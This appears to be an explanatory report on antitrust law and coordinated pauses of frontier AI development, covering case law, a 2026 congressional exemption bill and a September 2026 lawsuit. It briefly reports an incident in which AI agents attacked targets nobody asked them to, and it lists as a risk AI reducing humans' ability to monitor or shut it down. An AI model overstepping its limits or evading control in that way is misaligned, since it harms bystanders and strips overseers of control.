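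1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
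5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what binds the developers to pause.

| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Only public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, with a serious risk of per se illegality |
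| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for doing what the law requires |

A voluntary pause is safe under antitrust law only if each company decides for itself. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), parallel pauses alone would not prove an agreement. But if one company announces that it will pause if a rival does, and the rival publicly accepts, a plaintiff can argue that the two announcements amount to an agreement. Plaintiffs who sued four AI developers in September 2026 built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

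With a mutual auditor, A and B sign no contract with each other, but each promises the auditor that it will pause if any participating developer's model fails. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason, but he warns that the promises would still work like a joint limit on output. A court can find an agreement among rivals even if they signed separate contracts. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court found such an agreement among film distributors that had each dealt with the same theater chain, knowing it had made the others the same proposal. Developers would join the auditor's scheme because their rivals had joined too.

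A legal requirement to pause avoids the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. OpenAI has asked governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. A requirement would protect only the pause it imposed. If the law required a one-month pause and the developers agreed to three months, they would need another defense for the remaining two.

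### How a credible pause proves an agreement

Plaintiffs often struggle to prove that rivals agreed on anything, because companies that fix prices rarely write it down. A pause that developers can trust would give plaintiffs most of the evidence they need. Felstead sees this as the central difficulty, since the features that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

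Suppose two developers, A and B, sign a contract to pause development when either company's model fails a test. The contract states what both will stop doing, so a plaintiff doesn't have to infer the terms from their behavior. When A's model fails, A notifies B, which creates a record of a message between rivals shortly before B stops work. Inspectors verify the pause by checking how each company uses its computers. If the findings go directly to the other company, they may also reveal how far the inspected company's research has advanced, which is competitively sensitive. A penalty for breaking the pause is the hardest term to explain as an independent decision, because a company acting alone does not owe its competitor money for releasing a product.

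The developers could remove some of these features, but then each would have less reason to trust the other. An auditor could keep the inspection results confidential, which would reduce the exchange of sensitive information without hiding the agreement. A secret contract would make the companies look worse in court and would not reassure other developers. The companies would probably have to admit to having an agreement and argue that it was reasonable.

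### Why a court might condemn a pause per se

A plaintiff would describe the pause as a promise by competitors to limit or delay supply. If the court agreed, the plaintiff would not have to prove that the developers have market power, as Hovenkamp (2026) explains in *Antitrust Law's Per Se Rule*. The developers also could not win by showing that the model was dangerous or that the pause lasted only a month.

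Delaying the release of a finished model fits the description of an output restriction fairly well. Halting training is a less clear case, since the training might never have produced a product anyone wanted to buy. *Restraints on Innovation* (Hovenkamp, 2026) lists only a handful of precedents about restraints on innovation or product quality. In one, lightbulb makers suppressed longer-lasting bulbs. In another, pasta makers agreed to use a cheaper mixture of wheat.

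In the closest case to an AI pause, the government accused carmakers of agreeing to slow the development of cleaner engines. The carmakers had been cooperating on pollution control, so the case is a warning that a joint project with a public-health purpose can become a way to delay. The court never decided whether the alleged agreement was illegal per se, because the case ended in 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement approved by a judge.

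Hovenkamp thinks such agreements can be harmful even though there are few cases about them. He cites estimates by the economist Robert Solow, who attributed about 87.5% of American economic growth in the first half of the twentieth century to innovation. Hovenkamp concludes that restraints on innovation very likely do more harm than ordinary price fixing, and that they attract fewer lawsuits mainly because prices are easier to measure. He thinks it is poor policy to let a cartel of AI developers decide how to control AI's dangers. However, Solow's estimate covers innovation across the whole economy, so it is weak evidence of how much harm would come from delaying one kind of AI model for three months.

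The third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which requires other developers to pause when one developer's model fails its tests, is the hardest to defend under antitrust law. If developer A shelves its own dangerous model, it can justify that decision without mentioning its competitor B. But if B must also stop work on a similar model that has passed its tests or not yet taken them, the agreement keeps B's product from customers because A's model failed. There may be good technical reasons for B to pause, since similar models may have similar dangers, but a court applying the per se rule would not consider them.

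### The engineers' safety defense

Even if the developers persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, they would still need a justification the court could accept. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that safety alone is not enough.

The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked on projects like bridges, factories and office buildings. Its code of ethics banned competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer based on background and reputation before discussing the fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

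The government sued the society in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts but argued that the ban protected the public. It said that if clients hired the lowest bidder, engineers would be under pressure to do inferior work that could hurt people. The trial court ruled against the society without deciding whether competition had ever caused dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the trial court should have considered the evidence on that question.

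The Court held in its opinion, available on Justia, that the evidence didn't matter. The safety argument assumed that the ban would keep fees from falling, so it confirmed the harm to competition that the government alleged. Under the rule of reason, judges consider only an agreement's effect on competition. Congress had already decided that competition leads to better products as well as lower prices, so judges could not reconsider "whether competition is good or bad".

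The Court also rejected a special rule for dangerous products. It observed that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, so exempting potentially dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that thinks competition is unsuitable should ask Congress for an exemption, as farmers' cooperatives and insurers have done. The 2026 bill on AI security collaboration, which would protect some delays, takes this approach.

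Under the decision, an engineer could still refuse on his own to discuss a price until he understood the job. Similarly, developer A can refuse to release a model until it is satisfied that the model is safe, but the decision does not support an agreement between A and developer B that neither will release one.

AI developers would make much the same argument as the engineers, that competition leads to unsafe work. The main differences are the size of the danger and the breadth of the restraint. The engineers' ban applied to every project, simple or complex, while a pause would begin only after a failed test and end when the models met a safety threshold.

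That narrower design might have mattered to Justice Harry Blackmun. In an opinion joined by Justice William Rehnquist, he called the engineers' ban "grossly overbroad". He wrote that the Court did not need to decide whether the rule of reason, as applied to the professions, could ever take account of benefits other than competition. But five of the eight participating justices endorsed the stricter reasoning, which lower courts must follow.

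### Arguments for treating a pause differently

Courts are cautious about applying the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to condemn the joint licensing of songs per se, although the arrangement literally fixed a price. It repeated that courts classify a practice as illegal per se only after considerable experience with it. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the college football case, for a similar point, but the Court said there that its decision was not based on a lack of experience with such arrangements.

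A pause triggered by failed tests is a new kind of agreement, so the developers have a real chance of avoiding the per se rule under *Broadcast Music*. Arguing that AI is a new industry would not be enough, because in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), a case about doctors' fees, the Court refused to justify the per se rule again for each industry. Even if the developers avoided the per se rule, they would still face *Professional Engineers* under the rule of reason.

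*NCAA* is more useful for the argument that some products, such as league sports, cannot exist without restraints among competitors. Developers could argue that a pause is equally necessary, but A and B already sell models without one. They would have to redefine the product as AI that people can trust not to cause a catastrophe, and the engineers could likewise have said that they were selling safe buildings. The Court also ruled against the colleges, finding their limits on televised games unlawful even under the rule of reason.

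Product-safety standards have much stronger support in the case law. Even in *Professional Engineers*, the Court noted that judges had upheld safety-related marketing limits that did not harm competition and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public. Its example, *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), concerned a hair-products company that restricted a wholesaler's sales, so it is not direct authority for an agreement between rivals.

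*Eliason*, an appeals court decision about safety standards for commercial refrigerators, is more relevant. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) calls it the leading decision on how standards bodies must behave. The court upheld the National Sanitation Foundation's standards and required a challenger to show either that the approval process was discriminatory or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable." Hovenkamp says that members of a standards organization may agree not to deploy or use a product identified as unsafe. He thinks a bare agreement to restrain AI innovation is unlikely to survive in court, although he allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change that. An expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel also suggested that a standards organization could address safety concerns under current law.

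Suppose developers A and B adopt a standard that no model capable of helping to build a biological weapon may be released until its safeguards pass a specified test. If A's model fails, B can still release its own model as soon as it passes. This would achieve much of what Alaga and Schuett want at the release stage without making B wait because of A's failure. Using a standard to stop training would be harder, because the developers would have to limit research before anyone had a finished product to test.

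Developers could also abuse a standard. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit arranged for their allies to vote against plastic conduit at a standards association, regardless of its merits. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to reject a rival's valve. The Supreme Court allowed antitrust liability in both cases. Leading AI developers would face the same legal risk if they wrote a safety test that favored their own models.

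Another reason for leniency, according to Felstead, is that a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly hurt people who had never bought or sold a model. This exposes a weakness in the reasoning of *Professional Engineers*, where the Court assumed that competition improves safety because buyers can choose among alternatives. Buyers have less reason to pay for safety when most of the danger falls on strangers, so competition may not produce enough of it.

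But the Court knew that defective products can hurt people who never bought them, as when a bridge collapses. It still refused to make an exception for safety, and said its answer would be the same even if competition sometimes produced bad results. One of the Chamber's experts also objected that once judges or agencies accept one benefit unrelated to competition, companies will ask them to accept many others. Harm to outsiders is therefore a good argument to make to Congress, but no precedent clearly allows a court to accept it.

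Of the four arguments, the one based on product-safety standards would be the safest defense for an agreement that only controls releases. To defend an agreement to stop training, developers would probably have to combine the argument from unfamiliarity with some benefit to competition, such as greater customer confidence in AI. That would be risky, especially since they could owe triple damages if they lost.

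### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a different kind of promise to hold back. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, the charter says, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

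OpenAI probably no longer considers itself bound by this promise. The charter on its website still contained the clause in late June 2026. But the five new principles that Altman (2026) published on April 26 in *Our principles* do not mention the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. In a policy agenda published that June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles guide its work.

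If OpenAI carried out its charter's commitment to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it, the first step would be easier to defend because a company can decide on its own to stop competing. Felstead points out that assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent, and the charter says OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". A court could then treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

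OpenAI would have one advantage over developers that merely agreed to pause. It would be contributing researchers or computing power to a joint project, so its promise not to compete might count as an ancillary restraint. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court discussed an English case from 1711 in which a man who sold his bakery promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise was lawful because it covered a limited time and area and made the business easier to sell. A promise by OpenAI to leave the AGI market indefinitely would be much broader. If the two companies combined most of their work, the government might also review the deal as a merger.

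The 2026 principles contain a vaguer commitment. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This does not bind OpenAI to pause. But if it agreed with competitors that none of them would proceed until they had solved such a problem, that would be a coordinated pause, with the same antitrust risk.

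## The 2026 Senate and House bill on AI security collaboration

On July 23, 2026, four members of Congress proposed an antitrust exemption for AI developers, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House). It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit a model that poses one. The provisions on sharing follow the 2015 cybersecurity exemption fairly closely, but the provision on delays is new, and it lets the companies decide whether a delay is necessary and how long it lasts.

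### From a 2025 proposal to a bill

The Law Reform Institute wrote a legislative proposal on the subject in 2025 and later advised the bill's sponsors, according to its authors' note in Just Security. On June 18, 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered a version as an amendment to a larger House bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) already has the main features of the present bill, including six covered risks and separate clauses on sharing and delays.

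Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed a similar amendment to the annual defense bill on July 13 (text in the Congressional Record, *Senate Resolution 801*, 2026). The next day, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill to protest the renewed war with Iran (Sivak, 2026, *Democrats block defense policy bill in protest of renewed Iran war*). Nine days later, Schiff and Banks introduced their proposal as a separate bill, and Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, did the same in the House.

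The sponsors made several changes between June and late July.

| | Latta's June 18 amendment | The July 23 bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the delay clause protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinating or making an agreement to delay or limit AI |
| Who receives notice of a delay | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
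| Who can seek an injunction under the bill | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
| What defeats the exemption when the government sues | An agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | The companies fail to prove their defense, or the Attorney General shows that their actions would probably increase the covered risks |
| Damage to infrastructure that threatens only economic security | Covered | Not mentioned |

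The June wording covered exchanges of information and assistance, so a court could have read it as protecting only talks about a delay. The senators kept that wording in their July 13 amendment, although they had already removed the FTC from the notice requirement. The final bill plainly protects an agreement to delay.

The June version also let either agency end the exemption by deciding that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge, and harm to competition is no longer a reason to withdraw protection from companies that prove their defense. This makes the exemption more reliable for developers, but it removes a check that would have protected their customers.

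### Supporters, opponents and status

The bill has support from both parties. The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) began with eight cosponsors, five of them Republicans.

The bill can appeal both to people who want AI companies to slow down and to people who want them to stay ahead of China. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists endorsements from groups including the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) adds a statement from the Heritage Foundation about Chinese espionage.

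Google is the only leading AI developer on either list, though the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic does not mean they oppose the bill. Google's John Connell said the bill would help companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks, but its text protects such work only when it concerns one of the six risks.

Most of the opposition has been to antitrust exemptions for AI companies in general. Two Senate Republicans apparently rejected the idea on September 15, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog. The Trump administration's "moat-digging" complaint, reported by Law360, was about a request for a broader exemption than the one in this bill. The state attorneys general who commented on the federal guidelines oppose special rules for particular industries, presumably including AI.

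Both chambers referred the bill to their judiciary committees on July 23. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action in the House by late August, and neither committee appears to have acted since. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so if the bill does not pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The defense bill offers another route to an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure in mid-November, so the bill's contents were not yet final.

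Congress could also act on distillation without changing antitrust law. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help companies counter foreign distillation.

### The six covered risks

The exemption applies only to work on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which means the potential for any of the following:

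1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distills, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely and significant impact on security or on public health or safety.
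4. AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above or that benefits one of the four countries.

Unauthorized access includes copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and querying a model systematically in order to distill it.

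The list covers much that the 2015 act omits or leaves uncertain. The second risk includes a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, whether or not it harms a computer system, and a test showing that an unreleased model could help build such a weapon. Ordinary fraud, privacy violations and false statements by chatbots are not on the list, so developers would need another legal basis for working together on them.

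Some of the bill's wording is broad. Its official title refers to "frontier model risks", but the text never defines a frontier model and applies to AI of any size. The first risk also includes the possibility that China will develop a dangerous model without copying anything. American developers could use this to justify exchanging a good deal of information about their Chinese competitors if they could show that the purpose was national security.

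### Sharing information and assistance

The sharing clause protects two or more "non-Federal entities" that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. "Non-Federal entities" is a term from the 2015 act that includes companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments. The entities don't need a contract, as they would under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and they don't have to notify anyone.

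The companies can work together to identify, evaluate, test, analyze, investigate, prevent or mitigate a covered risk, so the joint bioweapons test would qualify. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so developer A could lend developer C two engineers or give it computing time for a test.

The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The bill defines this phrase more loosely than its ordinary meaning, allowing an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. If staff from A and C spend a day comparing test results and ten minutes of it discussing a conference, they would almost certainly keep their protection. If they spend two hours discussing which business features each company plans to add next, they might lose it. They could lose it for the whole day, because the bill doesn't specify how to divide an action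 into parts.

A company that receives information must use it for a covered purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For example, C might keep A's test results on a separate system that its product managers cannot open. If C uses the results to plan a rival product, C loses the exemption but A does not. This rule is sensible because A would be reluctant to warn C if A's protection depended on how C behaved afterward.

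The sharing clause does not permit price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 act also excludes exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans, but the new bill leaves out those two exclusions. This would make some useful work easier, since a list of suspicious accounts is partly a customer list and a test of an unreleased model reveals something about a future product. But it would also let companies that can show a security purpose exchange more of the information that helps rivals align their conduct.

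Wages are not on the list of exclusions either. A court would probably treat an agreement on pay as price fixing, because wages are the price of labor, and it might treat pay data as cost information. But the bill lets developers lend each other staff, which gives them a reason to discuss pay and to promise not to hire each other's researchers. An explicit exclusion would prevent disputes over whether the bill protects such conduct, without making security work harder.

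State law would be less of a problem under the bill than under the 2015 act. The bill borrows that act's definition of "antitrust laws", including Section 5, but adds that state laws count as consistent with federal law "to the extent they do not conflict". This wording helps bring stricter state laws within the exemption, although a state could still argue that its law conflicts. The 2015 act's separate clause overriding state restrictions would have settled the matter, but the bill lacks it.

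### Agreements to delay or limit AI

The delay clause protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce a covered risk by delaying or limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. This covers almost everything in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. Tests can themselves be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so an agreement to do less testing can reduce risk.

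Before the delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the department's approval and do not have to wait for a reply. By contrast, companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the government.

The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and doesn't require the companies to end it when the danger has passed. Protection also doesn't depend on whether the delay was necessary or whether a milder measure would have worked. A developer acting in good faith could therefore agree to a one-year delay when two months would have been enough, and still keep its protection.

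The notice rule fits a sudden danger better than a standing agreement. Suppose companies A and B sign a contract in January to pause work if either company's model fails a weapons test, and a model fails in September. They can notify the department before they stop work, but the contract has existed since January, and under Section 1 the agreement itself is the offense. They could send a notice in January instead, but they might not be able to describe the "specific" risk yet. The sponsors could solve the problem by allowing one notice when companies sign such a contract and another when they act on it.

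The exclusions for price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts and price exchanges apply only to the sharing clause. The drafters may have limited them this way because a plaintiff could call almost any joint delay a boycott, so applying every exclusion to the delay clause might have left it with little effect.

That reason doesn't justify leaving out price fixing. Suppose A and B agree to charge every user at least $500 a month for a model that is good at finding software flaws. They could argue that the high price is a way of "otherwise limiting" its use by criminals. A court would probably doubt that security was their exclusive purpose, but the bill doesn't rule out the argument.

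The delay clause also applies to AI in general, not just to the companies' own models. Three cloud companies could agree not to host a startup's model and claim they were limiting its deployment to reduce a weapons risk. This would be a boycott, so the sharing clause would not protect it. Under the delay clause, they would have to give notice and prove their purpose, but the startup might lose most of its customers before a court considered the evidence.

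### The sponsors' summary

The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* from Senator Adam Schiff's office, overstates the bill's safeguards. It says companies must notify the Justice Department "before any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for an agreement to delay or limit AI, as Schiff's press release correctly states. Developers could compare suspicious accounts, test each other's models or lend each other staff without telling the department.

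The summary also lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that "stays illegal", without explaining that these exclusions apply only to sharing. Its description of what companies can do mentions shared information and assistance but not delays. Banks's press release also omits delays from its key provisions, but Schiff's includes them.

A judge would apply the bill's text, not the summary, so the errors would not change the law. But they could affect the vote, because members of Congress who read only the summary might think the bill was about information sharing and that the department would hear about every joint project.

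### Proof, secrecy and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the companies have to prove it applies. A plaintiff would first have to show that the companies' conduct violates antitrust law. The companies would then have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely to address a covered risk. If they fail, the plaintiff can still recover triple damages.

The 2015 act doesn't spell out such a burden. The burden discourages abuse, but it also makes the protection less useful to honest companies. Judges usually need evidence to decide what someone's purpose was, so companies that had done nothing wrong might still have to hand over years of emails. They would also be less likely to get the early dismissal that makes a full exemption attractive. For joint testing, which is probably lawful anyway, they might win more quickly by arguing that the plaintiff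 had not shown harm to competition.

The Justice Department would have to keep notices about delays secret, even from people who request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction under the bill. Secrecy helps security because a notice might describe a weakness that the companies have not yet fixed. But Congress could protect the details without hiding the agreement itself, as it did for joint ventures in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under this bill, customers and state attorneys general might never learn that a delay resulted from an agreement. The bill preserves private suits over conduct outside the exemption, but customers are unlikely to sue over an agreement they don't know about.

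The Attorney General could ask a judge to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defense. If they did prove it, the Attorney General would have to show that the companies' actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Evidence of higher prices or fewer choices for customers would not be enough.

### Sharing account data to stop distillation

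According to Schiff's office, Anthropic found that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. The pattern is easier to see when developers compare accounts.

Suppose developer A finds 500 accounts that use the same few network addresses and send similar prompts. It wants to send developers B and C the account details, the addresses and coded versions of the prompts.

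A developer first has to connect the campaign to a covered risk. The first risk requires the involvement of a foreign government or an entity it owns, controls or directs. That link could be difficult to show for a private Chinese company such as Moonshot AI, which White House science official Michael Kratsios has accused of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The sixth risk is easier to use because it covers systematic querying that creates a substantial risk of a cyber or biological weapon, whoever is responsible. The developer doesn't have to identify the culprit with certainty, since the bill covers the potential for such harm. If the campaign turned out to be an American startup copying a harmless writing tool, it would probably not qualify.

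A can then send the data without notifying the Justice Department. It should remove what each account paid, because the sharing clause does not permit companies to exchange price information. B and C have to keep the data from their sales teams, since some of the 500 accounts may belong to genuine customers B and C would like to win.

Each company can now decide by itself which accounts to block. The companies can also discuss technical countermeasures, which the Frontier Model Forum's director said its members had not done. If all three agree to block the same accounts, they may be organizing a boycott, which the sharing clause does not permit. They could try the delay clause instead, arguing that blocking accounts limits the use of AI. But they would have to send a notice first, and a customer they blocked by mistake could sue and make them prove their purpose.

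The bill would therefore make the first stage of cooperation against distillation much safer. It might also allow joint blocking, though this is less certain. Blocking is a large part of any defense against distillation, so it would help if the sponsors stated which clause applies to it.

### A joint 60-day delay of a cyber-capable model

Now suppose A and B are each about to release a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. On March 1 they agree to limit access for 60 days to organizations that maintain important software, so that those organizations can fix the flaws before criminals get the same tool.

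Companies have a reason to delay general release jointly because, as Just Security points out, a Chinese lab that wants to distill the new capability needs access to only one of several comparable models. If one company released its model to everyone, another that waited would lose customers and gain little security. The article suggests that companies might also coordinate to give the government more than the 30 days' access that a recent executive order envisages.

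The agreement concerns an offensive cyber weapon, which is the second covered risk. A and B send their notice on March 3, describing the weapons risk and the 60-day limit on access, and the delay begins on March 4. They have met the notice requirement, and the Justice Department does not have to respond.

By April 10 the software organizations have fixed nearly all the flaws. The bill does not require A and B to release their models early. It has no rule on extensions, but if they extend the delay to 120 days, they should probably send a new notice, because the scope of the restriction has changed.

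Customers later sue, claiming that the delay made them pay $50 million more for older products. If they prove a violation and the companies prove their defense, the customers get nothing. If the defense fails, the companies owe $150 million. The outcome could depend on a few internal messages. For example, if a manager at A wrote that 60 days would give the company time to catch up with B's coding features, A might fail to prove its exclusive purpose. B would argue that its own motives were sound, and the bill's phrase "the entity's actions" gives that argument some support. But the delay clause also requires the companies to coordinate for an exclusive purpose, so a court could decide that B loses its protection because of A.

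The Attorney General could try to end the delay early. If a Chinese developer released a similar model on day 20, the Attorney General might argue that the delay had increased the overall risk by leaving American companies without access less able to defend themselves. That argument is well suited to the bill, whereas showing that customers were overpaying would not defeat a proven defense. A court might not decide either question within 60 days.

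### Whether the burden of proof and injunctions are enough

The bill's supporters think these safeguards make abuse very unlikely. Just Security cites the burden of proof, the internal controls, notice of delays and the threat of an injunction, and stresses that conduct outside the exemption would face every existing penalty. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, said the exemption was "well crafted" to minimize the danger of information sharing between rivals.

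The burden of proof is the strongest part of this case. A company that relied on the exemption could owe triple damages if it failed to prove its motives, so it would have good reason to keep careful records, keep sales staff out of meetings and refuse any side agreement on prices. Supporters can also argue that requiring advance approval would defeat the exemption's purpose, because a developer that discovers a serious cyber risk may need to act within days.

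Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that if companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This should appeal to people who suspect that the companies exaggerate their fear of antitrust law. The companies would still face some legal risk, however, because they would have to prove their purpose in coordinating.

Critics of AI industry cooperation worry that companies could use a genuine security project as cover for anticompetitive conduct. Through the Project Glasswing consortium, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix software flaws. Madhavi Singh warns that the consortium could become a front for an illegal cartel and argues for regulatory oversight. Hovenkamp's objection to letting a cartel of AI developers decide how to control AI's dangers applies more directly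 to the delay clause.

On this view, the burden of proof addresses the wrong question, which is whether developers acted in good faith. It catches companies that lie about their reasons, but developers can sincerely believe in a delay that also benefits them. The company with the most popular older model loses least by waiting, and its managers may find the case for more waiting persuasive. A test of whether the delay is necessary might catch such cases, which a good-faith test would miss.

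Injunctions have a similar weakness, because they depend on an Attorney General who has heard only the companies' account, in a notice that outsiders cannot see. The department's antitrust lawyers would also need technical help to judge whether a delay increased the risk of a cyberattack. An administration might challenge every delay because it wanted faster AI development, or none because it was friendly to the companies.

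The supporters have the better argument on sharing. Warnings and test results rarely give companies a way to raise prices, a security purpose is fairly easy to prove, and the clause excludes the most dangerous topics. The critics are more convincing on delays, which could harm customers much more, yet the bill has fewer exclusions for them and doesn't limit how long they can last.

Congress could correct part of this imbalance by restoring Latta's June wording, which let either agency act against unreasonable anticompetitive conduct. Either agency could then challenge a 60-day delay that grew to a year without good reason, even if the companies were sincere. But developers would again have to worry that an agency might change its mind about an agreement they had already carried out, which is the uncertainty they want the exemption to remove.

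## The September 2026 call to slow AI and the lawsuit against it

On September 12, 2026, seven weeks after the collaboration bill reached Congress, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four developers under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, claiming that those public statements amounted to an illegal agreement.

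### Amodei's request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

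His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei distinguished this from a halt, since developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. The outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

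The antitrust problem arises in the second step, parts of which Amodei called "legally challenging". He wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to attend but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to a passage quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

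That request is narrower than the plan it was meant to support. A waiver for conversations would let developers discuss a limit on progress but would not clearly let them adopt one, and adopting a limit carries most of the antitrust risk. If the waiver were only a promise by the Justice Department and the FTC not to sue, it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing. The waiver would also have no force abroad, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe "has nobody to ask" for one.

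### How the rival leaders replied

*'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", and a three-word statement from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI. Altman added that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also agreed in public.

The table shows how the plaintiffs use the statements, based mainly on Stan's account of their complaint.

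| Date | Statement | Role in the plaintiffs' case |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei proposes that developers coordinate | The offer |
| September 12 | Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree with him | The acceptance |
| September 14 | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation | Proof of intent, because OpenAI knew of the legal risk |
| September 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, says it has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation that the companies are cooperating |

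AI companies have said for years that antitrust law holds back their safety work, yet on September 14 Altman, who heads one of the largest, said his company could begin without any new protection. He may have meant only evaluators and common safety practices, which existing law probably permits. But he was responding to an essay that also proposed limits on progress, and he did not clearly separate the two.

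### What the November sequel asks for

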